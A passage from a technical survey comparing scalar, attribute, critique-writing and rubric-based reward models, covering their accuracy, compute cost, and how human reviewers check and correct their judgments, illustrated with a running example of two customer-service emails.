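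These gains could come from writing critiques when judging answers, from training on critiques, or both. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, supplied preference labels for both kinds of reward model and example critiques for the one that writes them. A paragraph on each answer's faults carries far more information than a preference label, which carries one bit about a pair. The model might therefore have learned to judge better from the example critiques, even if it never wrote one in use. To separate the two causes, researchers could train a model on the critiques and then have it score answers without writing any.

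The gains also depend on which critiques are used in training. When Ankner and colleagues trained the scoring layer on the larger model's critiques instead of the reward model's own, the average fell by 5.60 points for the 8B model and 3.03 for the 70B model. For the 8B model, this drop was larger than the gain from writing critiques.

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* tests three starting models, each trained on 5,000 pairs that people had labelled. The third, Command R, had already learned from a large amount of preference data. Another model writes the critiques, both in training and in testing. Averaging the four RewardBench categories equally gives these results:

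| Starting model | No critiques | Critiques by Command R+ | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 49.7 | 54.7 | 58.0 |
| Command 35B, base | 56.5 | 61.4 | 68.0 |
| Command R 35B | 69.5 | 61.1 | 70.4 |

The paper reports that GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised average accuracy by 16 and 14 points for the two base models, but its scores by category support gains of only about 8 and 11. For Command R, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques added one point, and critiques from each of the other five writers lowered the average by 4 to 8 points. A reward model that already judges well seems to gain little from critiques, and poor ones can make it less accurate.

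More preference data also reduced the advantage of critiques. With critiques by Command R+, the advantage was clear at 5,000 to 50,000 training pairs and had mostly disappeared by 200,000, though it lasted longer on reasoning and trick questions. Training on 5,000 pairs with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo worked better than training on 200,000 without critiques, so the paper estimates that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs. This estimate applies to a developer who has few labels and access to a stronger model.

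Since GPT-4 Turbo also writes the critiques during testing, the reward model might simply be repeating GPT-4 Turbo's judgment. The researchers tested this with Command R+ by asking it to score the answers directly. On reasoning, it gave the better answer a higher score in only 6.7% of cases, far worse than the reward models that read its critiques. But accuracy so far below chance suggests that Command R+ often gave both answers the same score, which counted as a mistake. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well Command R+ could judge the answers. When it wrote a critique before each score, its accuracy rose to 36.9%, perhaps partly because it gave fewer ties.

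In a newer comparison, the scalar model scored higher. DeepSeek built two reward models with 27 billion parameters, one scalar and one that writes critiques. Whitehouse and colleagues list 237,000 preference pairs as training data for each. The critique model also trained on 1.27 million other examples of judging, but on PPE it scored 62.2 and the scalar model 67.5. The critique model's score rose to 65.2 when it wrote 32 critiques and an additional reward model guided the vote. The difference was largest on pairs of computer programs, where the scalar model scored 68.8 and the critique model 50.1, no better than guessing. Even with 32 critiques, the critique model clearly outscored the scalar model only on checking precise instructions (70.4 compared with 66.0).

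This result suggests that the pattern in the RM-Bench table is not a general rule. DeepSeek's critique writer evidently did not check the programs well, whereas the newer generative models score 65 to 84 on code in RM-Bench. Critiques can help with calculation only if the model that writes them can do the calculation.

The two 2026 papers do not show how much of the recent progress comes from writing and how much from better language models. Both compare several ways of training a generative model on one backbone, but neither trains a scalar model on the same backbone and data, which would separate the two effects.

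### An older scalar model ahead on creative writing

Li and colleagues' table contains a striking exception to the advantage of generative models. UltraRM-13B, an older scalar model, has the highest score of all on LitBench, which tests judgments of creative writing, and one of the lowest on RM-Bench:

| Model | RM-Bench | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B (scalar) | 57.2 | 69.8 |
| UniRRM-14B (generative) | 82.7 | 63.1 |
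| RM-R1-14B (generative) | 81.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, no training as a judge | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained with EnGRICH | 74.7 | 69.6 |

UltraRM leads EnGRICH by only 0.2 points, which is too little to matter. But EnGRICH was trained partly on LitBench's own training set and still did no better than UltraRM, a scalar model from an earlier generation. The two strongest models on RM-Bench did worse on creative writing than Gemma 3, which had not been trained as a judge.

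On WQ-Arena, another writing benchmark in the table, EnGRICH scores 65.2 and UltraRM scores 59.1, so UltraRM is not better at judging writing in general. It is safer to conclude that skill at finding errors does not carry over to judging stories, and that a critique adds less when there is no error to find. A developer who wants a reward model for fiction should choose it by its results on fiction, not by its average score.

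### Cost per judgment

A scalar model processes each answer once and generates no text. ArmoRM's explanation adds almost no compute to this, because its gating network has less than a thousandth of the model's parameters and reuses an internal state the model has already computed while processing the prompt.

Writing a critique takes time, and J1's models settled at around 500 tokens per comparison. Suppose the employee's request takes 50 tokens, email A 210 and email B 125. A scalar model reads the request with each email, 435 tokens in all. A generative model of the same size reads 385 tokens and writes 500, so it processes about twice as many. It takes more than twice as long, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another.

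Some attribute models require more computation than a critique. A compositional preference model uses 13 questions to score each email, so it would process the same 435 tokens 13 times, or about 5,700 tokens, not counting the questions. It outputs only a number for each question and can answer the questions in parallel. A developer can avoid much of the repeated processing by storing the model's internal states. Without this storage, the model does over six times as much processing as one critique requires.

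The computation required grows when a training algorithm needs to rank several answers to the same prompt. With eight answers, a scalar model processes eight texts. A model that compares answers in pairs needs 28 comparisons to cover every pair, or about 14,000 generated tokens, and twice that if each pair is compared in both orders. Lai and colleagues compared each answer with one fixed reference answer in their training runs, which reduces the total to about 4,000 tokens. The version of J1 that scores one answer at a time generates 300 to 400 tokens for each, or about 2,800 in total.

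Sampling many critiques further multiplies the compute required and improves accuracy only slightly. With 32 critiques per pair instead of one, J1's 8B model improved from 59.8 to 61.3 on PPE. Averaging up to 16 critiques helped Critique-out-Loud only on reasoning, by at most 0.70 points. Within reasoning, accuracy rose consistently only for answers of one or two sentences, and for longer answers it fell after eight critiques.

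Using a larger model is a better use of computation than generating more critiques with a smaller one. J1's 70B model scored 69.6 on PPE with a single critique, which takes roughly nine times as much computation as one from the 8B model. With 32 critiques, the 8B model used more than three times as much computation as the 70B model and scored eight points lower.

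## How people check and correct each kind of explanation

People check reward models at two scales. The shop employee who received email B wants to know whether one verdict was right. A critique is more useful for this than attribute scores, because the employee can compare its sentences with the email but can do little with a score of 3 alone. A developer wants to know how the model behaves over the 100,000 or more judgments of a training run. Attribute vectors suit that task better because a program can average them, which it can't do with sentences.

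### Checking 100,000 judgments

Suppose that the developer stores the attribute scores from 100,000 judgments, all made with the weights from the second email table. A short program can then calculate how much each attribute contributed, on average, to the winner's lead. Grouped by type of request, the results might look like this:

| Attribute | Customer emails | Coding questions |
|---|---|---|
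| Correctness | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Instruction following | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Tone | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Conciseness | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Average lead | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In customer emails, instruction following counts for more than three times as much as correctness. The developer may or may not want this, but would be unlikely to notice it from single cases. The developer could then find cases like email B by listing the emails that won despite a correctness contribution of −0.4 or worse.

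Averages also make it possible to detect small changes over time. If the contribution of correctness varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of its average over 100,000 cases is 0.5 / √100,000, or about 0.0016, so a change of 0.01 from one month to the next would be noticeable. Such a change may occur because users are asking different questions, the language model is writing different answers, or an update has changed the scorer, as when a new version of Claude lowered essay scores by 133 points. Scoring the same few hundred stored answers every month shows whether the scorer has changed, because the questions and answers stay the same.

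Scores also make it possible to compare groups of judges in ways that free text alone would not allow. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) studies how reviewers get from scores on separate criteria to an overall score. It uses three sets of 27,000 reviews of the same conference papers, one written by people, one by GPT-4o and one by Llama 3.1 70B.

An average can't show whether the scores are right, so someone still has to look at answers. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that a language model rate every case and people rate a subsample. In the simplest version, if the model's correctness scores average 4.1 over all 100,000 answers, and average 0.3 higher than people's on 500 randomly chosen answers, the corrected estimate of the average is 3.8. Kim also shows that human ratings are more useful when people do more of the ratings that the model predicts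 poorly. For the emails, people might rate tone more often than length.

None of this would reveal how many winning emails leaked a home address, because the vectors have no column for privacy.

### What counting leaves out of a critique

A set of 100,000 critiques at 500 tokens each comes to 50 million tokens, far more than anyone will read. A developer who wants an overview has to sort the critiques into categories, usually with another language model, and count the critiques in each.

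Sorting critiques into categories discards much of the detail that made them useful. Among the five sampled critiques of the emails, one praised B for including the address and another objected to it. A sorter with the categories "length", "accuracy", "tone" and "content" would file both under "content". Recording whether each remark favours A or B would separate them, but the count still wouldn't show that the objection concerned a customer's private data. The sorter would also file a delivery date wrong by a day and one wrong by a month under "accuracy".

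The developer can add finer categories but has to think of each one first, so the resulting attribute list has the same kind of gaps. Critiques still have an advantage because the original text is available after sorting. A developer who learns about the privacy problem in March can search February's critiques for the word "address", but cannot find the problem from February's vectors. The search will miss emails whose critiques omit the address, because those critiques look the same as critiques of emails without one.

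A program that checks whether rationales match their verdicts can also make mistakes. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judge models in several languages, used a program to read each judge's rationale and infer which verdict it supported. The program agreed with human annotators on 95% of the rationales by Gemini 2.5 Pro but on only 54% of those by Qwen3-32B, with 24 to 39 rationales per judge. Someone who trusted the program could have concluded that Qwen3-32B's rationales often contradicted its verdicts, when the program had misread many of them.

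The same annotators found that rationales supported their verdicts about as consistently when the verdicts were wrong as when they were right. They flagged reasoning that contradicted its conclusion in only 1.8% of cases. Checking a critique for internal contradictions will therefore catch very few errors, so a reviewer has to compare its claims with the answers.

### CriticGPT

Researchers at OpenAI tested early on whether critiques help people make that comparison. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of computer code. CriticGPT attaches comments to quoted passages of the code, and a person rates the answer.

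To measure whether a critique found the real problem, the researchers needed code with known bugs. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractors also ran a critic model on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. Each contractor then compared three model-written critiques with one made from their own bug description.

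The contractors rated every critique from 1 to 7 on several features, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it covered all the severe problems, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues explain that a single rating would not show how a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim differs from one that makes two minor objections that are both true. They used an overall rating from the same form to train a reward model, which they then used to train CriticGPT.

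Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes. The second figure is a better indication of how CriticGPT would perform in practice, since most of its training data had inserted bugs. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique.

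The critic models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's drafts, the resulting critiques had fewer invented bugs than the model's own but more than those of people working alone. These teams covered about as many real problems as the model did alone, so people mainly helped by removing false claims. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a second contractor preferred the team's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

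McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second contractors who saw no critique lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of critiques, because the answers reviewed with critiques included only those in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. It also counts a lowered rating as a success even if the contractor believed a flaw that CriticGPT had invented.

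### Whether explanations help people catch a wrong verdict

Later experiments separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, and the results are less encouraging. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023) already described the danger in its title.

The most detailed test comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right more often than individual people overall, at 87.7% compared with 75.1%. On the 280 sentences about which it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers concentrated on these sentences and showed different groups different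 parts of the rater's output:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly lower than with no help |

The full output helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so it gave no significant gain overall. Evidence alone was the only form that helped when the output was right and did no harm when it was wrong. For the emails, this suggests showing a reviewer the sentence with the delivery date next to the order record, and withholding the line "Answer B is therefore the better answer" until the reviewer has decided.

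This advantage did not last as the same pool of raters gained practice. Their accuracy without help on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence then made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy. A developer who tests explanations on newcomers may therefore choose the wrong one for a permanent review team.

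Written reasoning helps more when readers can follow each step. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from a US law school admission test, along with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%. The explanations raised the share of correct AI answers that people accepted from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong ones that they replaced with the right answer from 27.5% to 47.5%. Even with explanations, people failed to fix more than half of the AI's errors, and each group had only 20 people.

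On visual puzzles, the same kind of text did not improve accuracy. In a separate study with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. An explanation of why an email feels cold may be more like the explanations of puzzles than those of logic questions, since a reader can't verify it line by line.

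Better models do not necessarily write explanations that are easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a justification lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper splits right and wrong answers by whether a reader without the justification had judged them correctly, then averages the reader's accuracy over the four groups with equal weight. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

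The more accurate models tended to get lower scores, mainly because the readers, which were also language models, had more trouble spotting flaws in these models' justifications for wrong answers. Preference training had a similar effect on one small model, Tulu 3.1. When its wrong answers to school mathematics problems had first fooled readers, seeing the justifications helped them catch 72% of the errors before this training and 60% after it. In a check with 19 students, people judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, but with about 150 judgments of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance. The two remedies that worked both added outside information, either from other attempts at the same problem or from a fact-check. This fits the DeepMind experiments, in which evidence helped more than reasoning.

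Another possible remedy is to show people the case for both sides. In *Confirmation bias*, a study of 192 people by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), seeing arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not overall. Jain and colleagues showed people one argument for each verdict, which neither helped nor hurt. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the others. People tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was right. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, though people did no worse than without help.

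Asking reviewers whether they agree with a critique is a particularly weak check. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a paper on language models' disregard for truth, 300 people read an AI judge's assessment and reasoning and then said whether they agreed. The paper reports strong agreement but notes that seeing the assessment first probably influenced them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence, so the people who most need the evidence may be the least likely to open it.

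All of these experiments tested text, evidence or probabilities, not attribute vectors. A vector contains no argument, so it may persuade reviewers less than a fluent critique, but scores reported to two decimal places can look more authoritative than they are.

### Three corrections to the email example

A reviewer who finds a mistake in an attribute score can correct it by changing the score and recalculating the total. In the second email table, B beats A by 3.7 to 3.5, and B has the top score of 5 for instruction following. The user asked for an offer of a refund, but B words the offer vaguely, so the reviewer lowers the score to 4. Instruction following has a weight of 0.3, so B's total falls to 3.4 and A wins.

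The reviewer could have known in advance that this score was worth checking. Dividing B's lead by each weight gives the size of the error that would bring the two emails level:

| Attribute | Weight | Error in one score that would erase B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.4 | 0.5 points |
| Instruction following | 0.3 | 0.67 points |
| Tone | 0.2 | 1 point |
| Conciseness | 0.1 | 2 points |

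An error of half a point in the correctness score would be enough to change the judgment, while the conciseness score would have to be off by two points. No similar calculation exists for the sentences of a critique. But the correction applies only to this case, so the next vague refund offer may again get a 5.

Changing a weight has the opposite problem, because it affects every judgment. As shown earlier, moving 0.1 of weight from instruction following to tone also makes A win. Suppose another user asks for five bullet points on the side effects of a medicine. Answer C gives five plain bullet points and scores 5 for instruction following and 3 for tone. Answer D is a friendly paragraph and scores 3 and 5. If their other scores are equal, C wins by 0.2 under the old weights but wrongly loses by 0.2 under the new weights that corrected the email judgment.

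In general, moving an amount δ of weight from attribute j to attribute k changes the lead in every comparison by

δ × (difference in score k − difference in score j)

For the emails this is 0.1 × (−2 − 3) = −0.5, which turns B's lead of 0.2 into a deficit of 0.3. Since the formula uses only stored scores, a developer can apply a proposed change to 100,000 past judgments in seconds, list every verdict that would flip, and have people read a sample before adopting the change. A model with a gating network, such as ArmoRM, has no such number to change, so the developer would have to retrain the network and then check what else had changed.

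The third correction concerns the home address, which no existing attribute covers. A reviewer who wants A to win could lower B's correctness score, but the address may be correct, and anyone who later reads the table will look for a factual error. If the developer trains on the altered score, the correctness attribute starts to include privacy. The proper repair is to add a privacy attribute, which requires privacy ratings for many answers and a new set of weights.

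In a critique, the reviewer can write "B reveals the customer's home address". Whether this changes the verdict depends on how the model responds to the sentence, which the replacement tests described earlier would show, and on how many critiques the developer uses. Suppose the probability of B was 0.98 after the first of the five sampled critiques, and drops to 0.05 when the reviewer replaces that critique with one about the address. The average over all five falls from 0.60 to 0.41, and A wins. If the new sentence had not affected the model's judgment, B would have stayed ahead even though the critique stated the objection. When the model judges the next email, it writes a new critique without the reviewer's help.

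### Correcting scores while a model is in use

Lowering B's score from 5 to 4 is an example of what researchers on concept bottleneck models call test-time intervention. A person replaces a wrong concept score and lets the model recalculate its prediction. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested how much this helps on pictures of fictional robots, whose type depends on the shape of their body parts. The true rule was known, so the researchers could simulate both perfect corrections and those of an expert who is right about each part 80% of the time:

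| Corrections per robot | Accuracy, perfect corrections | Accuracy, simulated expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% |

An ordinary image model without concepts reached 88%. Correcting one concept was enough to exceed that, because the procedure picked the uncertain concept most likely to change the prediction. The expert also did best with a single correction, and further corrections introduced more errors than they removed. A reviewer of attribute scores should probably correct only the few that could change the verdict.

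The experiments also reproduce the home address problem. In another version, the list of concepts included only the foot shapes that appeared in the training pictures, and 40% of the test robots had other feet. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Three designs that let extra information bypass the concepts also did no better than the ordinary image model.

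Corrections can even make a model worse. When an image model rather than the true rule supplied the concept labels, perfectly correcting the concept scores lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. The corrections erased useful information that the scores had carried beyond the concepts they were named for, a problem known as leakage. Many attribute reward models similarly learn from ratings by language models, so a developer should test whether correcting the scores improves the model's verdicts before asking people to correct them.

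Changing a weight can also make later corrections less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues forced the weight of one concept, whether the robot has knees, to zero. The model could not detect knees reliably, so its accuracy without corrections went up. But the concept mattered to the true rule, and correcting everything gained only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. Likewise, if a developer sets the weight of tone to zero because the tone scores are noisy, reviewers can no longer change a verdict by correcting the tone score.

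Checking more scores also takes more of a person's time. In a second task, models checked blurry pictures of Sudoku boards against 27 rules and passed uncertain boards to a person. At a target accuracy of 99%, the basic concept model could settle 58.8% of boards alone. This rose to 70.6% when a person verified up to three rules on each uncertain board, and to 88.5% when the person verified all 27. After subtracting the person's work, the saving was 66.6% in both cases, so verifying all the rules brought no further net saving.

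### Choosing which scores to ask about

People cannot correct scores during a training run with hundreds of thousands of judgments. Their work has a lasting effect only if it goes into the reward model's training data. Attribute labels for that data are expensive because, as Skirzyński and colleagues note, labelling m concepts costs m times as much as labelling one.

In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the amount of labeling needed by requesting only the most useful labels. Their concept bottleneck reward model scores ten attributes, including correctness, safety and readability, and multiplies the scores by weights that depend on the prompt. For each attribute, it predicts a range of plausible scores rather than a single number. Annotators also only have to choose which of two answers is better on one attribute,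 which is simpler than giving a score from 1 to 5.

The model chooses its questions by expected information gain. It makes several predictions for the same label, each from a slightly different version of itself, and calculates

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

Entropy measures uncertainty and is 1 bit for a 50% chance. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.) If every version gives email A a 50% chance of having the better tone, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero, because their predictions are the same. If half of them give A a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but each version alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is then 0.53 bits, and the model requests this label because the answer would show which versions are wrong.

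The accuracy of the attribute predictions rose faster with this rule than with randomly chosen labels. Requesting the labels with the widest range of predicted scores helped little. The accuracy of the verdicts was about the same under every method, so the rule mainly improved the explanations.

The test favoured the model. GPT-4o supplied the attribute labels in place of people, and the researchers computed the preference labels as a weighted sum of those attributes, which is the structure the model assumes. Real preferences may depend on things outside the ten attributes, such as a home address. The model also learns its attributes and verdicts together, which encourages leakage. With a newer language model as the base, extra labels brought little or no improvement, perhaps because the newer model had already seen the data.

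### From a correction to training data

A developer can use a corrected attribute score directly as a training example. The record "email B, instruction following, 4" trains the part of the model that predicts the instruction-following score and does not change the targets for tone and correctness. If the correction also reverses the verdict, the pair "A preferred to B" can help refit the attribute weights. One example among tens of thousands will hardly change the predictions or the weights, so the developer needs many corrections of the same kind.

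A corrected critique can be used in training in more ways than a corrected attribute score. The reward model can imitate the new text, learn to prefer it to the original, or be rewarded for giving reasons that match it, as in methods that train on human critiques. All three teach the model to write critiques like the corrected one, but they improve its verdicts only if the verdicts depend on the critiques.

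A critique can also be used to train the language model that wrote the email, without involving the reward model. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), a critic model comments on an answer and the language model revises it. If the revision is better, the two versions become a preference pair. For email B, the critique "remove the home address and correct the delivery date" would produce a new email B′ and the label "B′ preferred to B". Like ordinary preference data, the pair doesn't include the critique. But B′ differs from B mainly in the points that the critique raised, so the reason for the preference is much easier to infer than it is from a choice between A and B.

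This works only if the language model can carry out the advice. Given identical critiques, larger models followed them more closely and improved their answers more than smaller ones. Larger critic models wrote critiques that a judge rated higher, yet the revisions hardly improved on average. Kim and colleagues therefore reward a critique when it identifies a real weakness that the language model then fixes. An eight-billion-parameter critic trained this way was more useful than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. Language models did all the judging in training, so the method shows how to turn a critique into data but not whether people would agree with it.

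Written critiques and attribute scores also take different amounts of annotator time. CriticGPT's contractors took about 50 minutes per critique, so 1,000 critiques would take over 800 hours. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters judged about 25 sentences an hour, so 1,000 single ratings would take 40 hours. Scoring ten attributes for each of 1,000 answers could take 400 hours, though a rater who has already read the text needs less time for the second attribute. Using three raters per answer, as in HelpSteer2, would triple the total. Reviewing code also takes longer than checking a sentence, so these figures are only a rough guide.

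Editing a draft should take less time than writing a critique from scratch, but the draft influences what the editor changes. Contractors working with CriticGPT often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. A reviewer who starts from the three-sentence critique of the emails can quickly delete the false remark about the delivery date, but has to notice the home address unaided because the draft doesn't mention it.

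## Criteria written for each case and scored one by one

Per-case criteria can cover any issue, like a written critique, and produce scores that a program can add up, like an attribute vector. A person or a model writes a checklist, often called a rubric, for one prompt. A judge model then scores each answer on every item, and a rule turns the item scores into a verdict. By comparison, adding a privacy attribute to a reward model takes ratings for many answers, and adding a sentence about privacy to a critique may not change the verdict.

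### A rubric for the two emails

For the shop employee's request, a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has at most 100 words | 3 | not met | met |
| Apologizes for the late parcel | 2 | met | met |
| Offers a refund in clear terms | 2 | met | not met |
| Gets the details of the order right | 2 | met | not met |
| Has a warm tone | 1 | met | not met |
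| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 |

If the rule adds up the points, A wins by 7 to 5. As in an attribute model, the item differences add up exactly to the gap. B gains 3 points from the word limit and loses 2, 2 and 1 on the last three items. But a developer may prefer a rule that any answer breaking an explicit limit loses outright. B then wins with the same item scores, so a reader needs to know the rule as well as the items.

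It also matters whether the writer reads the answers before writing the criteria. Only someone who has read email B is likely to add an item about the home address, but that person can also pick items that favour whichever email already looks better to them.

### DeepSeek-GRM's principles

DeepSeek-GRM writes its criteria after reading the answers it will score. It first lists the criteria, which Liu and colleagues call principles, and gives each a percentage weight. It then analyses the answers and scores each from 1 to 10, without calculating the scores from the weights.

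In one published case, DeepSeek-GRM's scores don't match the weights it gave its criteria. A user complains that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply were wrong. Response 1 explains that the language model has no live data and describes how to research coins, while Response 2 gives a table of new prices. DeepSeek-GRM assigns 30% to accurate prices, 15% to updating the table, 20% to guidance on analysis, 15% to clarity, and 10% each to risk warnings and recommended sources. Its analysis credits Response 1 with guidance and clarity, Response 2 with prices and the table, and both with risk warnings and sources. Counting every credited item in full gives 55% for Response 1 and 65% for Response 2, but the model gave Response 1 a 7 and Response 2 a 5.

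Treating phrases like "scores well" as full credit is crude. The benchmark label favours Response 2, which is also doubtful, since a language model without live data probably invented the prices. Still, anyone who thought the percentages were used to calculate the verdict would have expected the other response to win. In a second case, the listed criteria are a program's correctness, base cases, logic and output format, but the scores that follow are for instruction adherence, usefulness, level of detail and relevance.

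Writing principles makes the verdicts more accurate. The full model averages 69.9 across its benchmarks, compared with 67.5 for a version that writes none. But GPT-4o's own principles did not improve its score on RewardBench's trick questions, which was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with them. It scored 77.8% when given only the principles that had already led to the right verdict. Liu and colleagues needed the labels to select those principles, so 77.8% shows what good criteria could achieve rather than what GPT-4o can write unaided. They also examined ten wrong verdicts per benchmark and found that most of the principles were sound but the weights sometimes caused the error. The weights therefore seem to influence the scores without determining them.

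### Rubric-ARM

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two eight-billion-parameter models, a rubric writer and a judge. The rubric writer reads only the prompt. It turns each explicit requirement into an item marked "hard rule" and adds items marked "principle" for general quality. The judge reads the prompt, both answers and the rubric. It first chooses a "gatekeeper", the most important item that it can check objectively, such as a word limit. Then it assesses both answers item by item and writes a justification and a verdict.

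In one example, a user describes the suffering that wars cause and then asks whether a thumb war, a children's game, is violent. One older reward model chose an answer about armed conflict, and another gave a confused judgment and chose neither of the two answers. Rubric-ARM's first hard rule required an answer to address thumb wars, and its judge rejected the answer that didn't.

The researchers first train the rubric writer and the judge by imitation, then train them one at a time with rewards. They keep the rubric writer fixed while rewarding the judge for reaching the right verdict and for addressing every rubric item in the required format. Then they keep the judge fixed and give the rubric writer a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the right verdict and 0 otherwise. This second stage rewards only the verdict, not the quality of the criteria, so it can reinforce a poor criterion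 that happens to lead to the right verdict.

The judge's verdict is also separate from its item assessments. The format reward trains the judge to mention every item, but the verdict can still depend on anything else in the emails, as it can with an ordinary critique.

Rubric-ARM averages 74.8 over ten benchmark scores. The same base model without this training averages 58.9 when it writes rubrics and judges with them, and the best RM-R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, averages 74.0. Xu and colleagues did not train a judge without rubrics on the same data, so these figures don't show how much the rubrics contribute. Their results for commercial models are more informative, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was tested both ways and averaged 64.9 when it judged directly and 71.3 with rubrics by GPT-4.1 Mini. Almost half of the gain came from the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, where the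 score rose from 13.2 to 42.5. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the score fell from 89.6 to 79.6. Rubrics seem to help most when a request has requirements that someone can list.

The paper also compares reward models by the language models they help to train. On a test of following precise instructions, a small Qwen model scored 77.3 before training, 76.0 after training on preferences labelled by ArmoRM (the attribute model), and 80.4 after training with Rubric-ARM. On two tests of general quality, its averages were 41.0 before training, 43.2 with ArmoRM, 47.9 with a scalar Skywork model and 51.7 with Rubric-ARM. ArmoRM and that Skywork model date from 2024, so part of Rubric-ARM's advantage may come from better base models.

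### Yes-or-no principles from human comments

The criteria can also come from people. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA method called binary flexible feedback, which starts from the written reviews in HelpSteer3. From each review, a language model, DeepSeek V3, extracts principles that the answer fulfils or fails, such as "includes inline comments: no". It must quote the words that support each one.

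The researchers discard principles whose quotation doesn't match the review, those that the answer only partly fulfils, and those that the answer's other reviewers did not raise. This reduces 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that reviewers shared. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results against the reviews, and the majority agreed with 88.9%.

The reward model then reads a prompt, one answer and one principle, and the reward is

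r = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives email B a 90% chance of fulfilling "conciseness" and a 10% chance of failing it, r is log 9, or about 2.2. The verdict therefore comes directly from the item score. But the model handles only one principle at a time, so a developer who wants to use several has to supply a rule for combining them.

A version that answers immediately scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench, compared with 78.5 and 68.9 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. However, for these scores Wang and colleagues chose the principle that best suited each part of the benchmarks. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9. The remaining two-point lead on JudgeBench is too small to mean much.

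To test whether the model follows the principle it is given, Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs in which only one answer fulfils a named principle. The immediate version picked that answer 91.6% of the time. But the Bradley-Terry model, which doesn't receive the principle, picked it 89.5% of the time, so in most pairs the right answer must also be the better one overall. A harder test would have the model judge the same pair under two principles that favour different answers, such as conciseness and warmth for the two emails.

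A version that reasons in writing first did better on RM-Bench (86.2) and JudgeBench (81.4) but scored only 83.8 on PrincipleBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models focus on correctness at the expense of other qualities. This version also started from a different and smaller language model, which could explain some of its lower PrincipleBench score.

### Reversing a criterion or an answer

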